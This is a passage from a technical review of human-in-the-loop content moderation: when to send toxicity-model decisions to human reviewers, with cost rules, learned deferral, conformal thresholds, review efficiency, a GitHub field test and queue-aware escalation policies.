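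| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 3.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

Reviewing a comment with an even chance of being toxic gains nothing at these costs. Removing it automatically has a 50% chance of a mistake that costs 1, so the expected cost is the same as that of a review. Review helps most when a comment has only a one-in-six chance of being toxic. Comments with toxicity probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.5, but only the one at 0.3 is worth reviewing.

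The review band is centred on 0.5 only if both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty. For example, if the penalty is 1 for either mistake and 0.2 for a review, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

Review can also cost too much to be worth using. Decision risk is highest at the removal threshold, where it equals *C*ₙ*C*ₚ/(*C*ₙ + *C*ₚ). In Yadav's example that is 5/6, so if a review cost more than about 0.83, the platform should never escalate a comment. Raising the cost of a missed toxic comment from 5 to 1,000 would increase this maximum only to 0.999, because the platform could always remove the comment and risk a wrongful removal, which costs 1. A review therefore has to cost less than a wrongful removal. If a platform assigns almost no cost to wrongful removals, its lowest-cost policy is to remove anything suspicious and employ no reviewers.

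### Allowing for the reviewer's accuracy

A fixed cost for review leaves out reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer misjudges one in ten toxic comments and one in ten harmless ones, the expected cost of escalation with Yadav's values is 0.5 + 0.1 × [5*p* + (1 − *p*)], and the review band shrinks from 0.1–0.5 to about 0.13–0.29. If the reviewer misjudges one in five of each, the band disappears.

Reviewers also do better on some comments than on others. Learned deferral, which the research literature calls learning to defer, trains the model to take this into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the method. Their system minimises a total of this form:

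$$\sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,\ell^{\text{model}}_i + s_i\,\big(\ell^{\text{reviewer}}_i+\gamma\big)\Big]$$

Here *s* is 1 if case *i* goes to the reviewer and 0 if the model decides it, each ℓ is the penalty for an error by the model or the reviewer, and γ is an added penalty for each case sent to the reviewer. If the reviewer's error penalty is the same in every case, it adds to γ, so every review carries the same fixed penalty. If the reviewer's error penalty varies, the model should sometimes decide a case it is unsure about. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. It should normally pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide.

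The researchers tested the method on the records of criminal defendants and of patients. The decision-maker was a second classifier with information that the model lacked. In one experiment, they reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The deferring model learned to send it fewer cases from the affected group, and the best combinations were more accurate than either alone. Two fixed thresholds can't achieve this because they depend only on the score, not on what the case is about.

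*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule when all errors are equally serious and review is free. The model should defer to the reviewer when the reviewer's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability the model gives its most likely label. If the model gives its label for a sarcastic comment a 70% probability and reviewers get 65% of such comments right, the model should decide.

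Mozannar and Sontag train a model to do this by adding "defer" to its list of possible answers. During training, the model always gets credit for the correct label, but it gets credit for "defer" only on examples that the reviewer got right.

Their moderation experiment used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. A simulated reviewer correctly labelled about 83% of tweets in African-American English and 93% of the others. The classifier alone was right 89.5% of the time, and with learned deferral the combined system reached 92.9%. A simpler method reached 92.4% by training one model to classify tweets and another to predict whether the reviewer would be right, then using whichever had the higher confidence. Joint training helped more when data were scarce. On an image task with 2,000 training examples, it reached 70.1%, against 62.3% for the simpler method.

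Adding a fair reviewer doesn't guarantee a fairer system. With a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and other tweets, the simpler method nearly doubled the gap between their false positive rates. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for the reviewer alone and 0.449 for the two together.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) surveys later versions of the method, which choose among several experts. These could suit a platform with separate teams for different languages or policies. But every version needs comments that have both a trusted label and an ordinary reviewer's decision. If a platform treats its reviewers' decisions as the correct labels, the reviewers are right by definition, so learned deferral can't learn where they make mistakes and reduces to the rule with a fixed price for review.

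### Setting thresholds with a guarantee

A platform may find it hard to put a price on mistakes and prefer to limit an error rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to do this. From a set of *n* labelled calibration comments, the platform picks the least cautious threshold λ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha$$

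where R̂ is the average loss on the calibration comments, *B* is the largest possible loss on one comment and α is the limit. The second term allows for the possibility that the next comment produces the worst possible loss.

Suppose a platform wants to leave up no more than 5% of toxic comments without review. It collects 199 toxic comments and counts each one that scores below its lower threshold as a miss, with a loss of 1. The condition becomes (misses + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, which allows up to nine misses. The platform can raise the lower threshold until nine of the 199 comments fall below it. On average, no more than 5% of future toxic comments will then stay up without review, as long as they resemble the 199 calibration comments.

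The same approach can limit wrongful flags. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets a threshold for Detoxify, an open toxicity model, so that it flags at most 10% of harmless comments. At that threshold, Detoxify caught 70% of toxic ones. Most flags could still be wrong, because harmless comments usually far outnumber toxic ones. If 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, 1,000 comments would produce 56 correct flags and up to 92 wrong ones.

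The guarantee holds only if the loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. The number of missed toxic comments meets this condition, but the total cost of moderation does not, because widening the review band prevents expensive mistakes at first and eventually adds reviews that cost more than they save. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the average loss can in the worst case come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that don't meet the condition.

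A guarantee that holds on average over all the calibration sets a platform might have drawn can fail if the set it has is an unlucky one. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a stronger guarantee. The paper's task was to predict which of two texts people would prefer, but the method would work for moderation too. The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts the model's errors on the calibration items above the threshold and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. With 12 errors in 200 items, the observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could be almost 9%. If the limit is 10%, that is still low enough for the threshold to go lower.

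This margin for bad luck makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement with the human majority and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. They first used GPT-4-turbo alone, with the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration items. It judged 57.7% of the items but met the target on new data in only 47.5% of the runs. Their method, which passed uncertain items from cheaper models to GPT-4-turbo, judged 55.7% of the items and met the target in 90.8% of the runs. The models are old, but the statistical problem isn't specific to them. A platform that tunes its threshold on past data until the error rate looks just acceptable has roughly an even chance of exceeding that rate afterwards.

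The system of Jung and colleagues estimates its confidence by simulating annotators. It asks the model the same question five times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and averages the probabilities. This partly captured disagreement among people. An average of 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority on items that the system declined to judge, against 90.2% on items that it judged. However, the guarantee concerns only the majority's answer. If 51% of people consider a comment toxic, removing it counts as correct, even though almost half would object.

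### Why disputed comments are not always the costly ones

Yadav tested whether one signal can identify both the costly mistakes and the disputed comments. For each of 142,658 Civil Comments, a cheap commercial model answered ten yes/no questions in a single call. One question was whether the comment was toxic. Six covered kinds of toxicity (severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexual content), and the other three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

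Yadav compared two ways to choose comments for review. The first uses native confidence, which is the distance of the main toxicity score from 0.5, and sends the least confident comments first. The second uses the spread across sub-questions, which is the average entropy of the six answers about kinds of toxicity and is high when many of those answers are uncertain. A comment counted as disputed if it was in the quarter with the most annotator disagreement. The costs are those in the worked example above, averaged over all levels of coverage.

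| Order of review | Finding disputed comments (AUROC, higher is better) | Average cost (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Spread across sub-questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Best possible | 1.00 | 0.417 |

Native confidence was slightly worse than chance at finding disputed comments, but it reduced costs the most, though by only about a third of the possible saving. The spread across sub-questions found disputed comments much more often, but it reduced costs barely more than a random order did.

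Yadav argues that native confidence worked by accident. The model's raw scores were much too high, so Yadav recalibrated them with isotonic regression, which maps raw scores to observed rates using a curve that never falls. After recalibration, a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a probability of 0.24. That is near the removal threshold of 0.17 and inside the band where review is worthwhile, so the comments nearest a raw 0.5 happened to be ones where mistakes were costly.

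To check this, Yadav ranked comments by decision risk, calculated from the recalibrated scores, and got almost the same cost (0.505). Ranking them by how close their recalibrated scores were to 0.5 gave a cost of 0.554, worse than random selection. A platform could therefore improve its calibration, keep escalating the comments nearest 0.5, and end up with higher costs than before.

Whether the two goals conflict depends on how a platform weights its mistakes. Yadav treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic. Annotator disagreement is highest when that share is one half, but decision risk is highest at one sixth, because a missed toxic comment counts as five times as bad as a wrongful removal. If the two mistakes counted equally, disagreement and risk would both be highest at one half.

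Yadav's other tests fit this account. Native confidence gave lower costs than the spread when a missed toxic comment was at least three times as expensive as a wrongful removal, but higher costs when it was twice as expensive. Yadav reports that native confidence did better in 12 of 15 settings, which combine five cost ratios with three prices for review. Because the price of review affects both signals equally, it is more accurate to say that native confidence did better at four of the five ratios. Yadav considers ratios of three or more realistic but offers no evidence of what ratios platforms use.

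How well the spread across sub-questions identifies disputed comments also depends on which questions are used. When Yadav instead used the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets, the AUROC for finding disputed comments fell to 0.52, lower than with any three of the six questions about kinds of toxicity.

The spread also helps some models more than others. On 435 comments that several models scored, it raised the AUROC for finding disputed comments from 0.56 to only 0.61 for the commercial model, but from 0.58 to 0.66 for gpt-oss-120b, a general language model. For Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, native confidence had a higher AUROC than the spread (0.75 against 0.68). Perspective's training data included Civil Comments, which may be why its confidence tracks those raters' disagreements.

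The result did not carry over to another dataset. On 7,599 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, the spread had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. Yadav suggests that questions about kinds of toxicity don't match the reasons people disagree about hate speech. This explanation is plausible, but Yadav did not test whether questions designed for hate speech would do better.

### Finding disputes with a panel of prompts

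Asking about different values may work better than asking about different kinds of toxicity. Wawer and Chudziak built a panel of five GPT-5.4-Nano agents, each prompted to emphasise a different concern: preventing harm, understanding context, community norms, free expression, or the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification.

Wawer and Chudziak then measured how similar the five justifications were and whether at least four of the agents reached the same decision. These two measures sort comments into four patterns. Annotator disagreement is on a scale from 0 to 1.

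| Justifications | Decisions | Comments | Average annotator disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different | Mostly the same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Mostly the same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

They focus mainly on the 127 comments where the agents wrote similar justifications but reached different decisions. They argue that these agents probably understood the comment in the same way but weighed its harms and benefits differently. These were also the comments people disagreed about most. In one, the writer says that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying everything "we" built. All the agents noted the attack on a group, the degrading language and the political context, but those concerned with harm and community norms wanted to remove the comment, while those concerned with free expression and the law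 wanted to keep it.

The panel reached an AUROC of 0.72 for finding the most disputed comments by combining the split in votes with the difference between justifications. The split in votes alone reached 0.66, and the difference between justifications alone reached 0.68. A small classifier trained on the panel's outputs for 200 labelled comments reached 0.73. The combined measure lost its advantage when all five agents received the same prompt instead of different ones. The pattern was similar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3.

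The table also shows that this would be hard to use as an escalation rule. The agents' decisions were split on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so sending every split decision to a reviewer would leave the model to decide less than a quarter of them. Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating the cases where the agents agree on both the decision and the justification. But people disagreed more about those comments than about the ones where the agents agreed for different reasons (0.59 against 0.34), although the 0.59 is uncertain because it comes from only 41 comments. Each comment also requires five written justifications, which cost far more than a single score.

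No professional moderators took part in the study, so it does not show whether reviewers would make better decisions with this system. Wawer and Chudziak also acknowledge that a model's justification may be an after-the-fact rationalisation. If so, similar justifications are weak evidence that the agents understood a comment in the same way.

### Predicting disagreement directly

If a dataset records how raters voted, a model can learn to predict their disagreement without a panel. Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained a classifier with two outputs, one for toxicity and one for annotator disagreement, which they define as

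$$d = 1 - 2\,|a-0.5|$$

where *a* is the share of raters who called the comment toxic. If three out of ten did, *d* is 0.6. An even split gives 1, and a unanimous vote gives 0.

The system produces an interval for the likely level of disagreement alongside the conformal set of labels. It escalates a comment if the set contains both labels, or if the upper end of the interval is above a threshold that moderators choose. A platform can therefore escalate a contested comment even when the model predicts the majority vote with high confidence.

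Learning the two tasks together helped a little. Review efficiency rose from 0.408 to between 0.408 and 0.420, depending on the version. At best, that is 12 more errors found per 1,000 reviews. (These figures cover only the escalations that the label sets triggered.)

The predictions of disagreement were too imprecise to pick out contested comments without also flagging many others. In the most accurate versions, the intervals were about 0.64 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so a comment with a predicted disagreement of 0.5 could have an interval from 0.18 to 0.82. When Villate-Castillo and colleagues set the threshold to catch 85% of the contested comments, the system also flagged about 56% of the uncontested ones. With another method of building the intervals, the system caught 95% and wrongly flagged 43%, but the intervals contained the true value only 79% of the time instead of the intended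 90%.

Some of this imprecision comes from the labels. Suppose 30% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, so its true disagreement is 0.6. If ten raters judge it, chance alone will make their recorded disagreement differ from 0.6 by an average of 0.20. The best model's average error was 0.17 on comments with at least ten ratings, so a better model might not reduce that error much. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 raters per comment, which would make the labels more reliable but more expensive.

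### What a reviewer can settle

Whether escalating a disputed comment helps depends on why people disagree. If raters lacked context, a reviewer who can open the whole conversation may find out who a phrase like "these people" refers to, which may settle the dispute. If some raters were careless, a more careful reading would settle it too. If the policy is unclear, a reviewer can decide the comment at hand, but a colleague may decide an identical one differently until somebody clarifies the rule. Bachar and colleagues' answer code for policy gaps is meant to get such rules clarified.

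Other disputes remain even when everyone understands both the comment and the policy. If half of all people would call a comment toxic and reviewers are no different from anyone else, two independent reviewers will disagree half the time, and the result depends on who is on duty. A panel is steadier, but if 40% of people consider a comment toxic, a majority vote among five reviewers will still remove it about 32% of the time.

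Yadav therefore describes escalation as shifting authority and liability to a reviewer, who need not uncover an objective truth. A reviewer can apply the platform's policy and take responsibility for the decision, even if no decision would satisfy everyone. Villate-Castillo and colleagues similarly argue that moderators should make the final judgement because they know the policy and the context in which it applies.

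The cost rule leaves this benefit out because it values a review only for the mistakes it prevents. In Yadav's example, a comment that splits people evenly has a decision risk of 0.5, equal to the cost of a review, so the platform gains nothing by escalating it. If the platform also valued human judgement on such a comment at 0.3, a review would be worth 0.8 and the comment should go to a reviewer. A platform could instead reserve some of its reviewers' time for disputed comments and use decision risk to choose comments for the rest. Either way, it has to decide how much human judgement is worth when there may be no mistake to correct.

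A platform that sends contested comments to reviewers has to decide whose disagreement counts. If 10% of raters call a comment toxic, its disagreement score under Villate-Castillo and colleagues' formula is 0.2, which suggests near-consensus. The score is the same whether those raters have nothing in common or are the only ones who belong to the group the comment attacks.

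## How much error a limited amount of review removes

Three numbers determine how much a team of reviewers improves a moderation system: the accuracy of the model alone, the review fraction and the review efficiency, which is the share of escalated comments that the model would have got wrong. Kivlichan and colleagues connect them in one identity:

$$\text{system accuracy}=\text{model accuracy}+\text{review fraction}\times\text{review efficiency}$$

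A comment ends with the right decision if the model is right about it, or if the model is wrong and a reviewer corrects the mistake. These two cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

$$P(\text{right decision})=P(\text{model right})+P(\text{reviewed})\times P(\text{model wrong}\mid\text{reviewed})$$

The identity assumes that reviewers are always right. If they sometimes err, it gives an upper limit.

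Suppose a platform receives 100,000 comments a day, its model classifies 95% of them correctly, and its reviewers can check 5%. The model makes 5,000 mistakes a day and reviewers see 5,000 comments. If 40% of the escalated comments are mistakes (an efficiency of 40%), reviewers correct 2,000 of them, and accuracy rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 97%. At an efficiency of 10%, they correct 500, and accuracy reaches only 95.5%. Escalating comments at random would raise accuracy to 95.25%, because the efficiency would equal the model's error rate of 5%.

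Reviewing 5,000 comments at 30 seconds each takes about 42 hours in every case, which is a day's work for seven people who each review for six hours. At 40% efficiency, reviewers correct a mistake every 75 seconds, and at 10%, every five minutes. *QUEST*, which describes Facebook's simulator of its review queues, reports that actual handling times range from a few seconds to many minutes and that productive hours often differ from total hours at work.

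### Why each extra review corrects less

Escalation by uncertainty starts with the comments that the model is most likely to have got wrong, so each further batch contains a smaller share of mistakes. Even at a score of 0.5, a calibrated model that takes the likelier side is wrong only half the time, so its review efficiency can never exceed 50%, which makes 40% a good result. These invented figures continue the example above:

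| Comments reviewed | Mistakes in the latest batch | Total corrected | System accuracy | Reviewer time per extra correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 480 | 95.5% | 1 minute |
| 5,000 | 1,520 of 4,000 | 2,000 | 97.0% | 1.3 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1,100 of 5,000 | 3,100 | 98.1% | 2.3 minutes |
| 20,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 | 99.1% | 5 minutes |
| 100,000 | 900 of 80,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 44 minutes |

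The first 5,000 reviews add 2 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the staff to handle 10,000 adds another 1.1. The last 900 mistakes are ones the model made with high confidence, and finding them all would require reviewing every comment.

Review efficiency can be higher with a bad model than with a good one, because a bad model gives reviewers more mistakes to find. If reviewers had taken the less confident half of the items in Hu's tests of small language models, described earlier, the identity gives an efficiency of about 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and 23% for Qwen2.5-32B. But the system's final accuracy would have been 83% with Llama and 98% with Qwen. A fairer comparison uses what Kivlichan and colleagues call review effectiveness, the share of the model's mistakes that reviewers correct. Reviewers would have corrected about 64% of Llama's mistakes and 84% of Qwen's.

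### The first large benchmark

Kivlichan and colleagues built their benchmark in 2021 to imitate a platform that trains a model on one kind of comment and then uses it on another. They trained each model on Wikipedia discussions and tested it on both that collection and Civil Comments, which came from about 50 English-language news sites. They compared an ordinary BERT model with the three methods described earlier (Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and SNGP) and with an ensemble of SNGP models. They trained each of the five with an ordinary loss function and again with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy harmless comments so that hard ones have more influence on training.

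For each model, a simulated reviewer corrected between 0.1% and 20% of the comments, starting with either those with the highest toxicity scores or those scored nearest 0.5.

Accuracy compares the results poorly when toxicity is rare. Only 2.5% of Civil Comments was toxic by the definition used in this study, so a model that labelled every comment non-toxic would have been 97.5% accurate. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore preferred a version of AUROC for the whole system. To calculate it, they varied the model's threshold and, at each setting, gave every reviewed comment its correct label.

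Kivlichan and colleagues report that escalating comments by uncertainty instead of toxicity score raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. For the platform in the example above, 30 points would mean 1,500 more corrections from the same 5,000 reviews. The system's AUROC rose by only about 0.01, but on Wikipedia the models alone already reached 0.97, which left little room to improve. The gain there was still larger than the gain from any change of model, at every review fraction they tested.

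The five methods differed little. On Wikipedia, the AUROC of all ten trained versions was between 0.973 and 0.974. Monte Carlo dropout sometimes had the highest review efficiency on Civil Comments, but it never gave the best overall system because its predictions were slightly worse than those of the ensembles. A platform that escalates by toxicity score should therefore reorder its queue, which costs nothing, before it pays to run ten models.

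The choice of loss function had a larger effect on accuracy. On Wikipedia, focal loss raised accuracy by as much as sending 10% of comments to reviewers did with the ordinary loss. So the order of review matters more than the model for AUROC, but not for accuracy at a fixed threshold.

### How the models coped with news comments

The table shows results for the ordinary BERT model before any review. "Average review efficiency" is the efficiency of escalating decisions by uncertainty, averaged over every possible share of mistakes caught.

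| | Wikipedia, ordinary loss | Wikipedia, focal loss | Civil Comments, ordinary loss | Civil Comments, focal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 94.8% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| AUROC for toxicity | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average review efficiency | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

AUROC fell sharply on news comments. (Kivlichan and colleagues report a drop of about 0.28 in their text, but their tables show 0.17 to 0.20.) Accuracy still rose, because Civil Comments contains so few toxic comments. With the ordinary loss, the model was less accurate on this dataset than one that labeled every comment harmless.

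Kivlichan and colleagues also conclude that the models' uncertainty became less reliable on news comments, and that focal loss made it worse. They base this on average review efficiency, which falls in both cases. But review efficiency tends to fall whenever a model makes fewer mistakes, since there are fewer to find, and the model's error rate halved between Wikipedia and Civil Comments. Error-detection AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common mistakes are, stayed level or rose slightly, so the models' uncertainty still separated wrong decisions from right ones about as well as before.

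### When escalating by toxicity score works better

Escalation by uncertainty loses its advantage if a platform can review enough comments. Suppose that a model flags 4,000 of 100,000 comments as toxic, that 2,500 of those flags are wrong, and that the model also misses 1,000 toxic comments. A reviewer who starts with the highest toxicity scores mostly confirms correct flags at first, so the first 1,000 reviews might correct only 200 mistakes, compared with 480 under escalation by uncertainty. But after 4,000 reviews, that reviewer has checked every flag and corrected all 2,500 false positives. Escalation by uncertainty might have corrected only 2,100 mistakes by then, because it uses some reviews on comments that the model left up and doesn't reach the false positives with high scores.

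The crossover therefore comes at a lower review fraction when the model flags fewer comments. Kivlichan and colleagues found it between 2% and 5% on Civil Comments and, by most of their measures, between 10% and 15% on Wikipedia, where toxic comments were about four times as common. Escalation by uncertainty still gave a higher AUROC beyond those points. The crossover may not matter for a very large platform, because reviewers at Facebook could see only about 1.4% of posts, according to the earlier estimate.

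The two orders also correct different mistakes. Escalation by toxicity score can correct only false positives until reviewers have checked every flagged comment, so toxic comments that the model scored low stay up until then. Escalation by uncertainty corrects both kinds of mistake more evenly, which is an advantage only if the platform considers both about equally bad. The cost rule in the previous section shows how to shift the balance. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest escalating a mixture of high-toxicity and high-uncertainty comments on platforms that require a moderator to approve every removal.

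### What later studies confirm

Later studies of toxicity models have found similar review efficiencies. Villate-Castillo and colleagues reported 41% to 42% on Civil Comments with many ratings. In Mazzoni and Failla's test of Jev on Bluesky posts, about a third of the low-confidence decisions were wrong. The simple signal that Bachar and colleagues tested for gpt-4o-mini had an efficiency of 35%. The collections had different error rates, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that an efficiency between a third and two fifths is realistic when mistakes are fairly common.

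A second model trained to predict mistakes can exceed the 50% ceiling for a calibrated score. The error predictor that Bachar and colleagues built reached 71% because it used information that the language model's own probabilities did not reflect. For their test set, the identity gives an accuracy of 83% for gpt-4o-mini alone, 95% with the 148 reviews selected by the error predictor, and 96% with the 331 selected by the simple signal.

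The least settled part of the 2021 result is the claim that it is best to review the most uncertain decisions first. As discussed in the previous section, Yadav found that reviews near 0.5 can cost more than they save. This finding applies whenever a platform considers one kind of mistake several times worse than the other.

### A field test on GitHub

All of these efficiencies come from collections that researchers had already labelled. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) used escalation to label 124,757 new conversations from GitHub, a website where programmers discuss and share code. A small language model, Ministral, labelled each conversation as toxic or not and scored it from 0 to 10 on eight features, such as rising tension, subtle criticism and hostility towards a person. A second model, trained on 898 conversations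 that people had labelled in an earlier study, used these scores to predict whether the label was wrong.

The error predictor flagged 1,874 conversations, or 1.5% of the total. Two of the researchers read them in about 16 hours and changed 169 labels, which is nearly six minutes of reading per correction. Review efficiency, the share of reviewed conversations whose labels were changed, was 9%. Cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) had given an efficiency of 67.5% on the 898 training conversations.

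The error predictor had not become worse. Rahman and colleagues checked a sample of 5,000 conversations that it had not flagged, found 11 wrong labels, and estimated that 129 remained in the whole collection. Together with the errors already found, that makes about 298, or 0.24% of conversations, compared with roughly 9% in the training set.

| | Training conversations | New conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
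| Share of labels that were wrong | 8.7% | 0.24% |
| Wrong labels flagged | 69% | 57% |
| Correct labels flagged needlessly | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Review efficiency | 67.5% | 9.0% |

The error predictor flagged a smaller share of correct labels than before, but there were over 124,000 correct labels, so even 1.4% of them came to 1,705 needless reviews. Only 9% of the 1,874 conversations sent to reviewers had wrong labels. That was still nearly forty times better than chance, since reading the same number at random would have turned up only four or five mistakes. But a platform that estimates its staffing needs from a test set with many toxic comments could overestimate by several times how many corrections its reviewers will make per hour.

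Review raised accuracy from 99.76% to 99.90%, as calculated from the identity. Accuracy doesn't show most of the benefit, because 155 of the 169 corrections were toxic conversations that the model had missed. If the estimate of the remaining mistakes is right, the model found about 75% of the toxic conversations alone and about 90% with reviewers. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on only four missed conversations in the sample. The reviewers also saw the model's label and explanation, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

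Simpler signals would have worked badly here. When Rahman and colleagues tried the language model's stated confidence on the 898 conversations, the best threshold caught only 14% of the mistakes. They also tried flagging the 87 conversations on which a second language model, Qwen3-14B, disagreed with the first. Only about four of those labels were wrong, fewer than would be expected in 87 conversations chosen at random. The two models seem to have made the same mistakes.

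### What happens when comments have to wait

The identity gives every correction equal weight, although a late one prevents less harm. If a comment attracts views evenly for 50 hours and a reviewer corrects the decision after 30, the review prevents only 40% of the harm. With that delay, 2,000 corrections a day prevent as much harm as 800 immediate ones.

Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. *QUEST* includes a simulated example in which a review centre has 1,660 hours of staff time and 1,601 hours of work, so staff are busy 96.4% of the time. The average comment waits 189 seconds for a decision. If managers assign another queue to the centre, the work rises by only 3%, to 1,653 hours, but the average wait rises to 1,343 seconds, about seven times as long. The cause is the loss of spare time, which falls from 59 hours to 7. With so little slack, a backlog that builds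 up in a busy hour takes a very long time to clear. (Facebook ran the example on simulated data and disguised some figures, so it shows the direction of the effect and not its exact size.)

Facebook therefore sorts review jobs into queues by language, region and suspected violation, according to *QUEST*, and gives each reviewer access to the queues that match their skills. Within a queue, software ranks the jobs by a formula and can reorder them as new information arrives. One formula multiplies a post's predicted views by a weight for its topic, so that posts likely to spread get an early review. Another adds a term that grows with waiting time. Giving that term more weight reduces the number of jobs that exceed the promised time limit but makes urgent jobs wait longer.

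Fixed thresholds work badly when the number of uncertain comments varies from day to day. Suppose a platform can review 5,000 comments a day and sets its review band so that 5,000 comments fall inside it on an average day. On a quiet day, only 3,000 do, and reviewers run out of work even though many comments just outside the band would have been worth checking. On a busy day, 7,000 fall inside, and 2,000 of them wait until the next day.

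Lykouris and Weng point out another weakness of fixed thresholds, which is that a band around the average doesn't account for how much the harm of the posts inside it varies. One kind of post might be equally likely to be very slightly harmful or very slightly valuable. Its average harm is zero, so it is as borderline as a post can be, but a wrong decision hardly matters. Another kind might be worth keeping nine times in ten and do serious damage the tenth time. Its average may be clearly on the safe side, yet reviewing such a post prevents far more harm.

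### An escalation rule that responds to the queue

The mixed policy that Lykouris and Weng propose, called BACID, compares the risk of leaving a post unreviewed with the length of the queue. It divides posts into types, such as text and video or finer categories based on a model's output, and works like this:

1. When a post arrives, the platform provisionally removes it if posts of that type do more harm than good on average, and otherwise leaves it up.
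2. The platform calculates *r*, the expected loss per minute from that provisional decision. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and the post has a probability *p* of being toxic, *r* is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*.
3. It multiplies *r* by ℓ, the number of minutes for which people will view the post. The result is the expected loss if nobody ever reviews it.
4. It escalates the post if β*r*ℓ is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(*K*ℓₘₐₓ), where *K* is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ is the longest viewing time.
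5. When a reviewer becomes free, the platform multiplies the length of each type's queue by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. The reviewer takes the oldest post from the type with the highest result.

For example, suppose there are four types and people view every post for 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. Then β is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. A post with a 40% chance of being toxic has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2,500 = 1,000. Multiplying by β gives 10, so the platform escalates the post if ten or fewer posts of its type are waiting. A post with a 95% chance of being toxic has *r* = 0.05. The same calculation gives 1.25, so the platform escalates it only if at most one post of its type is waiting.

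When the queues are short, the platform sends even fairly safe decisions to reviewers. As they fill up, it escalates only riskier posts. The rule also limits waiting times, because a queue stops growing once it is longer than β*r*ℓ. In the example, the queue for posts with a 40% chance of being toxic can never hold more than 11.

Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation where staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. Overall, the reviewers could handle at most about 63% of the posts. BACID's loss stayed close to that of an idealised benchmark with the same staff, while five other policies did much worse. One of the five adjusted the share of posts it escalated to match both arrivals and staffing, but ignored how many posts were waiting. Like the overloaded centre in *QUEST*, it probably failed because it kept reviewers fully occupied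 on average, so chance backlogs never cleared.

The simulation and the proofs assume that reviewers are always right, that the platform knows in advance how long people will view each post, and that a post does the same harm in every minute. Lykouris and Weng list these as open problems. A platform can predict views, as Facebook does, but it would underestimate the urgency of a post that starts quietly and then suddenly spreads.

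With thousands of types, most queues would be nearly empty and the rule would escalate too many posts. For that case, Lykouris and Weng group types with similar review times and count the posts waiting in each group.

### Learning only from reviewed comments

BACID requires an estimate of how harmful each type of post is, and a platform gets this mainly from its reviewers' decisions, which have the selective sampling problem described earlier. In the example at the start of this section, the model is right about 95% of all comments but only 60% of the escalated ones. If a platform judged the model by its reviewers' decisions, it would greatly underestimate the model's accuracy. If it retrained the model on those decisions alone, the model would learn almost nothing about the comments it scores with confidence.

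A common remedy, which Lykouris and Weng show can fail completely, is to treat unfamiliar types of post optimistically. The platform replaces its best estimate of a type's expected loss with the highest plausible value, which makes types with few labels more likely to go to a reviewer. As labels accumulate, the range of plausible values shrinks and the estimate becomes accurate.

In the example, half of the text posts are harmful, and people view each one for 10,000 periods. Of the videos, 95% are harmful, but people view each one for only 1,000 periods. The platform starts with no labelled videos. In the simulation, only text arrives for the first 5,000 periods, and after that 40% of new posts are videos. Because text posts stay visible for longer, an unreviewed one has a larger expected loss than a video, even if the platform assumes the worst about videos. The text queue is therefore always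 longer, and every free reviewer takes a text post.

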